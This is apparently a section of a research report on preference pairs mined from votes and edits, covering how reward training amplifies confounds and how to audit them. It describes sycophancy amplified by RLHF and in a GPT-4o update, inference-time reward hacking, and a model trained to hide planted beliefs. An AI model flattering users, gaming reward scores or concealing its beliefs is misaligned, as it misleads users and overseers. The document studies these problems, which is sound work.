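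Labels can also be consistent with one another without being correct. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) used a related method to find the first wrong step in mathematical solutions. They scored a batch of labels together, using the probability a language model assigned to each label given the earlier ones. The score was misleadingly high when every solution had the same label, regardless of where the errors were, so the team had to add a correction. With the correction, the method located errors up to 15 points more accurately than the same model did when it judged each solution separately.

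*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It defines coherence as the joint probability that the original language model gives to all of its answers, so the most coherent set of answers is the one that the model's training text makes most likely as a whole. The paper calls the complete process semi-supervised because the supervision comes from that text. The text is a good source of supervision for arithmetic, but on the nurses' strike the search settles on the position that best fits what people have tended to write, which is again the majority view.

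### Whether the preferences are consistent at all

The search assumes that a model has a coherent set of preferences to find. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested this for consumer choices in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, a short description of what a person wanted from a flight, a flat or a hotel room, then asked about the same items in two ways. For example, suppose two flights both cost $300, and a model estimates that the person would pay up to $400 for the first and $450 for the second. When asked how much the second fare could rise before the person had no preference between the flights, the model should answer $50.

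The team asked each model 300 questions, 15 times each, and looked for the set of dollar values that best fitted the average answers. The typical remaining error was 2 to 6 per cent of the price for flights and flats, and 19 to 45 per cent for hotels. No model's answers fitted a single set of values throughout. Depending on the model, in 2 to 12.5 per cent of the comparisons it clearly favoured opposite choices when asked in the two different ways.

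Because these are averages, more attempts wouldn't remove the conflict. A model can answer each wording consistently and still contradict itself between the two, and a vote on either wording alone would look like agreement. A developer who mines by majority vote may therefore be choosing the preference by choosing the wording. The experiment is limited, though, because the models were estimating a described person's wishes rather than stating their own, and the questions weren't moral ones. People also answer such questions inconsistently, and the study had no human participants for comparison.

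Ford and colleagues note that consistent answers wouldn't have shown that a model understood the person. Inconsistency is a reliable sign of a fault, because if two answers about the same person can't both be right, at least one is wrong. Consistency is a much weaker sign that the answers are right, and for moral questions factual correctness isn't enough either. A model that orders a hospital's waiting list by income could give the same order under every wording and be right about every fact it mentions, including how long each patient is likely to live. Most people would still find the order unacceptable, and asking the model another 64 times would show only that it gives that order consistently.

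## How the values in mined pairs reach a finished model

A confound in mined pairs affects users only if it gets into the reward model, survives any later training on other pairs, and changes which responses the policy gives. Each step can strengthen or weaken the confound. Much of the evidence about the last step comes from labelled comparisons and users' reactions, because few researchers have followed a mined confound through to a finished model.

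### What survives later training

Later training on human comparisons may correct errors learned from mined pairs. To test how much their mined pairs help, Askell and colleagues trained models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters on small sets of labelled pairs, either directly or after training on the mined pairs. The labelled sets covered human rankings of summaries, five kinds of ethical question, and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of an event.

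With 500 labelled pairs, earlier training on mined pairs clearly improved accuracy in models above about a billion parameters but did not help smaller ones. The larger models gained less with 5,000 labelled pairs. WorldPM's gains from vote pairs also mostly shrank as the labelled datasets grew.

The form of the mined pairs also affected accuracy. Comparing each text with itself under the labels GOOD and BAD, rather than ranking it against another text, raised average accuracy by about 5 points after 500 labelled pairs and 2 points after 5,000.

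This surprised some of the team. Their explanation is that ranked pairs teach the model a fixed order of texts, which later training may have to "unscramble" before it can teach a different one. An experiment with synthetic data seemed to support this. If they are right, one site's taste interferes with later training, and ten times as many labelled pairs reduce the problem without removing it. But results varied a lot between tests, and the team measured overall accuracy rather than any particular preference, such as one for long answers. The labels don't remove the site's taste either, because a model that learns to expect GOOD in front of long answers has still learned that voters like them, though it can probably set this aside more easily when later texts come without labels.

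The side experiment with human and machine comments shows how a confound can look like an improvement. When a model's comment replaced the worse human comment in each Reddit pair, the reward model later did much better on HellaSwag and somewhat better on summaries, with mixed results on ethics. Askell and colleagues suspect this is because models wrote all the wrong answers in HellaSwag and many of the summaries, but none of the ethics questions. A reward model that can recognise machine writing therefore has an advantage on the first two. The caption scorer that learned the same distinction did worse than guessing, because models wrote both candidates. A policy's own responses are all machine-written, so choosing among them is more like the caption test.

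Askell and colleagues didn't train a policy with these scores. They expected policies to improve roughly in proportion to the accuracy of their reward models, but Li and colleagues found that this can fail. Their scorers' ranking on a benchmark didn't predict which would be most useful for picking one of 16 responses. They then retrained a scorer on the policy's own captions, labelled by automatic checks. When they used this scorer to select captions, the share that mentioned a missing object fell 5.1 points below the policy's usual level, although the scorer did worse than before on every reward benchmark. A scorer trained on damaged captions learns how much a caption resembles a damaged one, and a policy's real mistakes may look quite different.

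### When a value and a style go together

Suppose a forum's voters reward answers that warn readers about risks, and these answers also tend to be formal. A reward model could learn to favour the warnings, the formality or both. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests which of two such features language models pick up.

In their test, a model reads about a user who keeps choosing between two AI assistants. For example, the user might always prefer an assistant that avoids harm and writes formally to one that is fair and writes informally. The model then predicts whether the user would prefer an informal assistant that avoids harm or a formal one that is fair. The team calls the moral principle a deep value and the style a shallow preference. They combined 11 deep values with 20 shallow preferences, in settings such as healthcare and finance.

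Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, released in 2024 and 2025, followed the deep value in only 30 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and every model was below half. Whether the models saw 5 examples or 40 made no difference. Explicitly instructing them to follow the deep value raised the figure to 33 per cent, while asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 25 per cent, apparently because the models often mentioned the surface features in their reasoning.

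These predictions aren't necessarily mistakes, because the examples fit both explanations equally well. Someone who always picks formal assistants may just like formality. The team accepts that the value isn't always the reasonable guess. People who checked the scenarios predicted the user's choice correctly 91 per cent of the time, but their task was easier because the team had told them which value the user held.

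The models also learned from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights, so the result is only indirect evidence about reward models. The link between a value and a style is also rarely perfect in mined pairs. WorldPM's slow progress beyond answer length suggests that a reward model needs pairs in which the value and the style favour different answers to learn which one matters. If an archive contains hardly any such pairs, adding more data from it won't help much.

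### How optimisation widens a gap

When developers train a policy with a penalty for drift, they try to maximise its average score minus β times its distance from the reference policy. (The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the new policy's average of log[new probability / reference probability].) For each prompt, the best possible policy is

new(y) = reference(y) × e^(score(y)/β) / Z

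where y is a response and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new policy is therefore proportional to the reference policy times exp(score/β). A gap between two scores multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response by e^(gap/β), so a smaller β, meaning a weaker penalty, has a larger effect.

In the earlier worked example, the confident wrong answer scored 0.85 more than the hesitant correct one. Suppose the reference policy gives the two answers equally often. With β = 0.2, training multiplies the odds of the confident answer by e^4.25, or about 70, which turns an even split into about 99 to 1. With β = 1, the split would be 70 to 30, the same as in the mined pairs, and with β = 5 it would be 54 to 46. Training therefore exaggerates the preference in the pairs when the penalty weight β is below 1 and weakens it when β is above 1.

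Most policies can also give a confident answer that is correct. If the reference policy gives all four kinds of answer from the example equally often, training with β = 0.2 produces these shares:

| Answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and confident | 25% | 88% |
| Wrong and confident | 25% | 12% |
| Correct and hesitant | 25% | 0.2% |
| Wrong and hesitant | 25% | 0.02% |

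Accuracy rises from 50 to 88 per cent, but the policy now almost never sounds hesitant, even when it is wrong. A developer who tracks only accuracy would miss this change.

Best-of-N has a similar effect. With the even split between a confident wrong answer and a hesitant correct one, it returns the correct answer only if all N responses are correct. It therefore returns the wrong answer 94 per cent of the time with N = 4 and 99 per cent with N = 7. Unlike training with a penalty, best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so in this simple case a gap of 0.01 would have the same effect as one of 0.85. With real responses, a small gap matters less because other differences often outweigh it.

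Best-of-N multiplies a response's probability by N × U^(N−1), where U is the share of the policy's responses that score no higher than it does, as long as no scores tie. With N = 4, the top response becomes four times as likely and a median one becomes half as likely. No response can become more than N times as likely, which limits how much more common a rare fault can become. If the policy gives the confident wrong answer 1 per cent of the time, best-of-7 raises this to about 7 per cent, while training with β = 0.2 could raise it to about 41 per cent.

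Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a general result about such changes. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. For any feature of a response, the change in its frequency is

covariance of the feature with e^(score/β) / average of e^(score/β)

where both are calculated under the reference policy. For a feature that a response either has or lacks, the change is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the feature's original frequency. A policy that already corrects a false belief nearly every time therefore has little sycophancy for training to amplify.

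Average scores can be misleading because training can make a model agree more often even when agreeing replies score lower on average than corrections. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies score 0.4 above a correction, while the tenth is so fawning that it scores 4.6 below. Agreement then scores 0.1 below correction on average, but training can drop the fawning replies and keep the others. If the model initially agrees half the time, training with β = 0.2 would raise that to 87 per cent.

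To see how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions where the user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing replies and 64 corrections and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. Best-of-N produced more agreement on these prompts as N grew, and less on the others. The theory concerns human comparisons, and the experiments didn't involve mined pairs.

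They also conjecture, but haven't tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the response, since people tend to favour answers that match their own beliefs. If so, rules that rely on the asker's judgment are more likely to teach sycophancy than rules that rely on other readers. The later-answer rule depends entirely on the asker, while most votes on Stack Exchange come from other people.

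A developer can counteract a known gap by penalising the responses that benefit from it. In the example with the even split, subtracting 0.85 from the confident wrong answer's score would restore the original balance. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest such correction for sycophancy. Their correction depends on a program that can recognise agreement, and a policy may learn to exploit that program's mistakes.

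A developer can also select less strongly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes four ways true quality can change as selection gets stronger: it can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. The scorer from Li and colleagues that had learned to distinguish human text from model text may fit the last pattern, since its picks were worse than random.

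### When preference training changes little

The formula describes perfect training, but real training can stop far short of it. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the positions that language models took on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, through the stages of training. At each stage, the models answered 550 questions several times, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

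The largest changes came when models learned to imitate example responses, before any training on preference pairs. On immigration, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model became 38 points more neutral after training on WildChat conversations. After training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and responses, the same model became 15 points more supportive. Further training on two standard preference datasets changed much less. The team thinks this is because the chosen and rejected texts in these datasets mostly take similar positions and differ in style.

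They describe the later changes as minimal, which seems to understate them. On climate change, training on one of the datasets raised the supportive share by 20 percentage points with reinforcement learning and by 27 with another method. Both increases are larger than the change Alpaca produced on immigration.

The team then made pairs in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it. The model already leaned towards supporting immigration. When the chosen responses also supported it, direct preference optimization raised the model's share of supportive responses by 53 points. When the chosen responses opposed immigration, the model moved only part of the way towards opposing it. Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty hardly changed the model's position in either case, though a smaller penalty allowed more movement. The training method and the penalty can therefore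 matter as much as the pairs.

This suggests that style preferences in mined pairs reach the policy more easily than opinions do, because two texts that take similar positions can still differ in length or tone. But pairs mined from a forum whose voters consistently favour one side of an argument would also differ in position, which pairs in the standard datasets mostly don't.

### Training on users' reactions

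The best evidence from live products comes from hearts and thumbs-up clicks. These are explicit judgments, so using them doesn't count as mining, but as with votes, people give them for many reasons and usually don't give them.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with Meta's chatbot, where users can add a heart to a message. About one message in a thousand gets one. The team trained a reward model on a million messages to predict hearts. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter policy, with the same weights for helpfulness and safety (0.7 and 0.3) but different weights for predicted hearts. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

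| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Change in response length | – | +1% | −2% |

The rise of "bye" shows every step from data to behaviour. In the training data, messages that contained the word were twice as likely as an average message to get a heart. Users often leave a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, so the word may not have caused the heart. Imitating the messages with hearts would have roughly doubled the policy's use of "bye", to about 1.4 per cent, but the version trained with the highest weight on hearts used it almost four times as often as before. That version sometimes said goodbye on every turn, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions.

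Developers can stop a confound early, as the team did with length. Before training the policy, they made sure that the reward model's scores depended little on length, and response length then hardly changed. They had less success with refusals. The reward model gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, because users rarely add a heart to them, and filtering the training data barely helped. The team relied on the separate safety score to counteract these low scores.

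Hearts measure something users like. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, predicted hearts had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts users gave, and new users who gave more hearts were more likely to be active a week later. But a rise of 28 per cent means only about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages, while every user gets the more cheerful tone. The biggest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual company. People who want company may welcome the warmth, but a follow-up question may be more useful to someone who needs help with a tax form.

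On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that its changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept sycophancy in check.

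A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the primary reward scores a correction 1 point above agreement, while the reward from users' clicks scores agreement 2 points above a correction. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, correction leads by 0.4, and training with β = 0.2 takes a model that agreed half the time to one that agrees 12 per cent of the time. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, agreement leads by 0.2, and the same model ends up agreeing 73 per cent of the time.

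OpenAI doesn't give its weights or show what the update would have done without the clicks. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. Meta's experiment is much better evidence of cause because its three versions differed only in the weight on hearts.

The account is more useful on why nobody stopped the release. OpenAI's automatic tests had good results, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and the company released the update on the strength of the positive results. A test based on users' approval is unlikely to catch a fault that users like. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI noted that 500 million people used ChatGPT each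 week and that no single default personality could suit them all.

### Values from the base model

A reward model is built on a language model that already has tendencies, so a preference that appears after training may not come from the pairs. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked ten leading reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer.

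Reward models built on Google's Gemma ranked words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", higher than Llama-based models did. The Llama-based models, built on Meta's Llama, ranked words about individual achievement higher, such as "success" and "skills". One developer trained a reward model from each base model with the same preference data. The Gemma version gave its top scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama version gave its top scores to variations of "Freedom".

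The original language models differed in the same way. To show this, the team used the formula for the new policy in reverse:

score(y) = β × log[new(y)/reference(y)] + constant

This lets researchers treat the difference between any two language models as the score that would turn one into the other. The team gave more weight to words the models were likely to use, so that very rare ones didn't dominate. "Freedom" had the highest score for turning a small Gemma model into a small Llama model, and "Love" had the lowest, apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" also outscored "Love" in all 21 comparisons between Gemma and Llama models of various sizes.

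Training on preference pairs reduced the difference between reward models built on Gemma and Llama but didn't always remove it. The team trained small reward models from both families on the same 77,000 pairs with the same settings. The gap narrowed during roughly the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. About 100,000 pairs from another dataset seemed enough to largely remove it. But a reward model built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Two older reward models built on Gemma and Llama still differed after more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because their training method deliberately preserved abilities of the original models.

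A well-informed person could rank either love or freedom first, so choosing a base model involves a value judgment, even if the developer only looks at benchmark scores. But the experiments mostly used one-word answers and didn't use mined pairs. Mined datasets are often much larger, which might weaken inherited preferences further, but only if the chosen and rejected texts differ in relevant ways. Millions of answers about Python, for example, may do little to change how a reward model ranks love and freedom.

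The base model can affect ability as well as values. In Fan and colleagues' main reinforcement learning experiment, the untrained control accounted for most of the improvement in mathematics. To find out what the pairs taught, a developer therefore needs to compare the trained reward model with the same model before training, or with a different base model trained on the same pairs.

### The evidence from mined pairs

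| Step | What experiments with mined pairs found | What researchers infer from other data |
|---|---|---|
| From pairs to reward model | WorldPM learned voters' preference for longer answers, and one caption scorer learned to tell people from models | How long the base model's values last |
| Through later training | Askell and colleagues found that rankings transferred worse than labels | Whether a particular preference, such as one for a confident tone, survives |
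| Choosing among responses | Li and colleagues found that the scorer trained on human and machine captions picked worse captions than chance | How sycophancy changes as N grows |
| Training the policy | Several teams improved policies at mathematics, code or general tasks, and training on self-agreement made a model's answers more uniform | How much a confound grows, and how this depends on the penalty |
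| Use by the public | No live test of a policy trained on mined pairs | Changes in tone, goodbyes and flattery after training on users' reactions |

The self-agreement result comes closest to showing that a mined preference carries over into a policy's behaviour, but it isn't an example of a confound because the rule selects for agreement directly. Teams that trained policies on pairs mined from votes, edits and conversations mostly measured how good the results were. They seldom measured whether the policy had also become more confident, more typical or more agreeable.

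There is still good reason to expect such changes, because a gap of 0.85 between two scores has the same effect on a policy whether it comes from paid annotators or upvotes. The size of the gap is less certain, because it depends on the archive, the base model and any later training.

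## How to audit a mining rule and what it taught

A developer who suspects that mined pairs contain unwanted preferences can look for them in the rule, the pairs, the reward model or the policy. A preference may be present in one and missing from the next, because the base model, later training and the drift penalty can all change it. Each kind of audit also misses different things.

| Object | How to examine it | What this can reveal | What it can't reveal |
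|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Test the linking assumption where something other than merit changed the votes, edits or order | Influences on the label that have nothing to do with quality | Which features a model will learn |
| Pairs | Look for features that differ within pairs and predict the label | What training could teach | Why the feature goes with the label, or anything about features that never vary |
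| Reward model | Score two versions of a text that differ in one feature | How much that feature changes the score | Where the preference came from, unless there is a control |
| Policy | Compare answers before and after training | What users will get | Which part of the training is responsible, unless there is a control |

### The rule

To test a linking assumption, a developer must state it specifically enough that it could be proved false. "Votes track quality" is too vague. A testable version is "Of two equally good answers, the one higher on the page doesn't get more votes." Researchers showed that this was false using Stack Exchange's switch to random order in 2009. The experiment that gave random comments an extra upvote tested a similar assumption about votes.

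Other rules allow similar tests. Stack Overflow rejected many edits only because two people were editing at once, so a developer can use these rejections to see what unjudged edits look like. For the continuation rule, the developer can move the cuts by a few hundred tokens and check whether the reward model still prefers the same answers. For self-agreement, the developer can reword the question and count the votes again. Each test covers only one influence, so finding that position affects votes doesn't show that the rest of the vote reflects merit.

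The developer can also ask groups of people with different aims to judge a sample of pairs, hiding the votes and dates but supplying the relevant facts. A label is probably an error if every group prefers the rejected text, and it is a value judgment if the groups disagree. A sample of 400 pairs is enough to estimate each group's rate of agreement with the labels to within about 5 percentage points.

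An AI judge is cheaper but has preferences of its own. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, compared GPT-5.1 with Reddit's voters on 10,418 pairs of comments giving academic or legal advice. GPT-5.1 agreed with the voters on about 30 per cent of the pairs, whereas people and AI judges agree on roughly 70 per cent of ordinary chatbot comparisons. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so either their preferences were nearly opposite or a program read the labels backwards. The paper reports that voters on academic questions preferred concise, informal comments and GPT-5.1 preferred long, formal ones. That difference is plausible, but an auditor who got such a low figure should check the labels before interpreting it.

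### The pairs

The results on Reddit's voters came from a method that Movva and colleagues designed to find preferences without guessing them in advance. It works like this:

1. A program turns each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one response's list from the other's.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active features, learns 32 features of these differences. About four are active in a typical pair.
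3. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the difference in words, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the team drops the feature if the results don't match its values better than chance.
4. A regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of being the chosen one, with length held constant.

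For responses A and B, the regression is

P(A is chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + βz + γd))

where z is the feature's value and d is the difference in word count, both rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1. If β is 0.4, a rise of one standard deviation in the feature multiplies the odds by e^0.4, or about 1.5, which turns an even chance into 60 per cent.

The first three steps find a dataset's measurable preferences, which are the features that differ within its pairs and that training could therefore teach a model to prefer or avoid. The regression then finds the expressed preferences, which are the features that predict which text is marked as chosen. Because the first three steps don't use the labels, a developer can check what a set of pairs could teach before deciding how to label it.

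Two datasets of human comparisons, PRISM and Community Alignment, show why this is useful. In both, people were asked to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differ mainly in tone and in whether they answer at all. Community Alignment's responses came from a single model prompted to give four responses with diverse values, and they differ more in content, such as whether they mention the environment. The way the responses were produced therefore limited which preferences people could express.

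Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets: Reddit's votes, PRISM, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), PKU-SafeRLHF and the Tulu 3 mixture. Some results from the non-Reddit datasets follow, given as percentage-point changes in a response's chance of winning.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
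| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Community Alignment | Uses paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |

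LMArena's visitors mostly voted against refusals, including correct refusals of harmful requests, while HH-RLHF's annotators preferred them. Developers often combine such datasets, which gives the reward model contradictory examples of when to refuse.

The low ratings for sustainability probably don't reflect hostility to environmentalism, which shows how these tables can be misread. Three quarters of Community Alignment's annotators described themselves as being in the political centre or on the left, and when the team read the pairs, they found that sustainability was irrelevant to most of the questions. A reward model could still learn to mark down any mention of sustainability, even in an answer about home insulation, where it is relevant.

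The named features don't capture everything either. They predicted the labels with an average score of 0.672, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a reward model trained on the same data scored 0.766. By the team's calculation, the features recovered 67 per cent of the reward model's improvement over guessing, so about a third of what a reward model can learn from the labels has no description. The team also checked the descriptions against reasons that annotators had written. At least one of a pair's active features matched the stated reason 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for features that weren't active.

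An average can also hide disagreement. Community Alignment records who made each comparison, which let the team estimate that 18 per cent of annotators preferred paragraphs to lists, even though annotators overall strongly preferred lists. Vote totals don't record who voted for what, so nobody can make such an estimate for pairs mined from them.

### Other audits of pairs

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) looks for a short list of written principles that would reproduce the labels. A language model proposes principles from the pairs, and a program groups similar ones and keeps one from each group. The method then tests these principles and keeps those that do well. It scores the list by the share of pairs on which a model following it makes the same choice as the original label. A list of principles is easier to discuss than 32 numerical features, but the method can only test principles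 that a model has proposed. Movva and colleagues report that their method found more than one and a half times as many significant preferences, and that the principles did not capture the votes against refusals on LMArena.

A different question is how often each value appears in the texts. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) drew up seven categories of values from the philosophical literature, labelled 6,501 texts from HH-RLHF by hand, and trained a classifier to label the rest. The most common category, wisdom and knowledge, made up 33.84 per cent of the chosen texts and 33.71 per cent of the rejected ones. Justice and rights made up 1.76 per cent of both. Under the log-ratio formula, the difference in wisdom and knowledge would change the score by only 0.004 points.

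HH-RLHF could still teach values. The two texts in a pair share everything up to the last reply, and the classifier read at most 128 tokens, so in longer conversations it may never have reached the part that differs. The counts are useful for finding gaps, though, because a dataset with hardly any conversations about justice can't teach much about it, whichever reply is marked as chosen.

Predicting labels well partly conflicts with explaining them in words. Wedgwood and colleagues compared five ways of finding features that predict the choices of AI judges. A sparse autoencoder like Movva and colleagues' gave 18 features, out of a possible 32, that a model could describe reliably, and it predicted the choices with scores of 0.61 to 0.66. Methods that had learned from the judges' choices scored 0.81 to 0.84 but gave at most six describable features. An auditor who wants an explanation will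 therefore get one that covers only part of the judge's behaviour.

The best evidence that reading the pairs can predict what a model learns comes from Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. They grouped the language model's internal features that tend to occur together. For each group of similar pairs, they measured which features were more common on the chosen side than in the rest of the dataset. This comparison removes effects found throughout the dataset, such as chosen texts being longer. They kept only results that had the same direction in both halves of the data.

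They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the pairs, which came from a public preference dataset called Dolci, and compared its answers before and after. The predictions accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in how much each feature changed for features measured across the whole dataset, and 58 per cent for features tied to a particular kind of prompt. As the audit had predicted, the model complied with more unsafe requests. It also became more flattering when users presented speculative physics. The prompts for the main comparison came from Dolci itself, so the predictions might be less accurate for other prompts. Dolci isn't a mined dataset, but the method needs only chosen and rejected texts, so it should also work on mined pairs.

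### The reward model

A simple audit of a reward model compares its scores before and after training. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, had GPT-4 Turbo mark 19 features in the texts of HH-RLHF and estimated how each affected a reward model's score. Other things equal, the model scored harmless texts 0.85 lower than harmful ones before training on HH-RLHF and 2.09 higher afterwards. Its bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

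After training, the reward model scored the rejected text higher in 26 per cent of pairs, including 8 per cent that it had ranked correctly before. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on only 34 per cent of the pairs that the reward model got wrong both before and after training, compared with 86 per cent of those it got right both times. Many of the pairs it got wrong both times may therefore have doubtful labels, though the two models could also share a bias. Either way, these pairs are a good place for an auditor to start reading by hand.

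Such comparisons still can't separate features that usually occur together. To isolate one, an auditor can rewrite an answer so that only that feature changes, and score both versions. But a language model asked to make an answer more confident may also tidy its grammar. *RATE* (2024) deals with this by comparing a rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite. Suppose a hesitant answer scores 2.0, a confident rewrite scores 2.9, and a second rewrite that makes it hesitant again scores 2.3. Going by the first two scores, confidence is worth 0.9. But both rewrites went through the same model, so the fairer estimate is 2.9 − 2.3 = 0.6, and the other 0.3 came from rewriting.

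*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses the same double rewriting to test features such as jargon. It measures how often a reward model scores the version with more of the feature higher, and how often this differs from what most people preferred on 100 such pairs. The comparison separates preferences that readers share from those that only the reward model has. But it treats the majority's choice as correct, so a bias that most of the raters share wouldn't count as a fault.

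Plausible explanations of a reward model's choices often fail such tests. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to propose reasons why one response had outscored another. They tested each explanation by adding the proposed behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower it. GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests 35 to 38 per cent of the time. Those from the best trained explainers passed 41 to 48 per cent of the time, depending on the reward model. Some failures may come from clumsy rewriting, but an explanation that sounds right is still weak evidence of why a response scored higher.

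None of this shows whether a preference came from the mined pairs or the base model, so an auditor should run the same tests on the base model before training and, if possible, on a second base model trained on the same pairs.

### The policy

Auditors can compare a policy's answers before and after training by counting features they suspect have changed, such as goodbyes or refusals. To find changes nobody suspected, they can compare next-token probabilities before and after training and list the tokens whose probabilities rose most. *Diff Mining* (2026) applies this method to a model trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models' preferences, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and then trained to hide those beliefs. The top tokens pointed to individual beliefs and to their common theme, AI. Different collections of text revealed different beliefs, so auditors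 need to try several.

Christian and colleagues tested a similar measure by training a small Gemma model to favour ten words connected with authority. When they weighted each change by how likely the models were to use the word, the measure recovered the planted words better than the alternatives they tried. Planting a known preference is a good check on any audit because it shows whether the method can detect that preference.

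To find out whether the mining rule caused a change in behaviour, the developer can train two more policies on the same texts, one with the chosen text in each pair picked at random and one with every label reversed. A change that also appears with random labels can't come from the rule's ranking, but it might come from the texts, the training settings or chance. If the ranking is responsible, reversing the labels should push the behaviour the other way.

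One comparison isn't enough if the policy generates the pairs for its next round of training. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, asked GPT-4o which features, such as conciseness or vividness, seemed to explain the preferences at each round. Under two standard methods, the mix of features moved further from the original with each round. A developer who audits only the first round would miss most of this drift.

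### A complete audit of a "later draft wins" dataset

The following case and its numbers are invented. A publisher of health leaflets has 20,000 pairs of consecutive drafts, and a developer wants to use them to train an assistant that answers patients' questions. The mining rule marks the later draft as chosen. The linking assumption is that the later draft would better serve a patient who asks the question.

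The publisher's records show that lawyers began to review most leaflets in 2021. Before then, revision replaced an exact risk such as "3 in 100 people" with a phrase such as "some people" in 4 per cent of pairs, and afterwards in 22 per cent. Leaflets on diet, which the lawyers never reviewed, stayed at 4 per cent. The vagueness therefore probably came from the legal review rather than a general change in how the authors wrote.

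The developer next picks 300 pairs with one main change each, hides the dates, and gives patients, doctors and lawyers the same medical facts. The table shows how often each group preferred the later draft. Each figure could be off by up to about 10 points.

| Change in the later draft | Patients | Doctors | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the language only | 92% | 94% | 91% |
| Replaces an exact risk with a vague phrase | 35% | 22% | 78% |
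| Adds advice to see a doctor | 54% | 41% | 86% |

Everyone likes the corrections, so the mining rule works for those. The groups know the same facts but disagree about the other changes, so those changes reflect value judgments.

The developer audits the whole dataset with Movva and colleagues' method. The later draft always wins, so the developer first puts it on a random side of each pair. Otherwise the regression would have nothing to predict. With length held constant, advising the reader to see a doctor raises a text's chance of being chosen by 24 points, stating an exact risk lowers it by 19, and spelling mistakes lower it by 31. No leaflet refuses to answer its question, so the audit can't show what the pairs would teach a reward model about refusals. A reward model trained on these pairs will still score refusals, but the scores will depend on the base model or on other features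 that refusals happen to have.

After training a reward model, the developer takes 500 answers from outside the archive and uses double rewriting to compare exact and vague statements of risk. The vague version scores 0.9 higher on average, which under the Bradley–Terry formula means it wins 71 per cent of the time. Before training, the same model scored it 0.1 higher, so the pairs account for about 0.8 of the gap. A second base model trained on the same pairs has a gap of 0.8, so the preference isn't specific to one base model.

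Finally, the developer trains policies and counts how many of their answers to questions about risk include a number.

| Labels used in training | Answers with a number |
|---|---|
| No training on the pairs | 60% |
| Later draft wins | 31% |
| Shuffled | 57% |
| Earlier draft wins | 79% |

The rule lowers the share of answers that give a figure by 29 points. Shuffled labels lower it by 3, so the order of the drafts accounts for about 26 points. Reversing the order raises the share, as expected. A patient who asks how often a treatment causes bleeding is now about half as likely to get a figure, ultimately because of the publisher's legal review.

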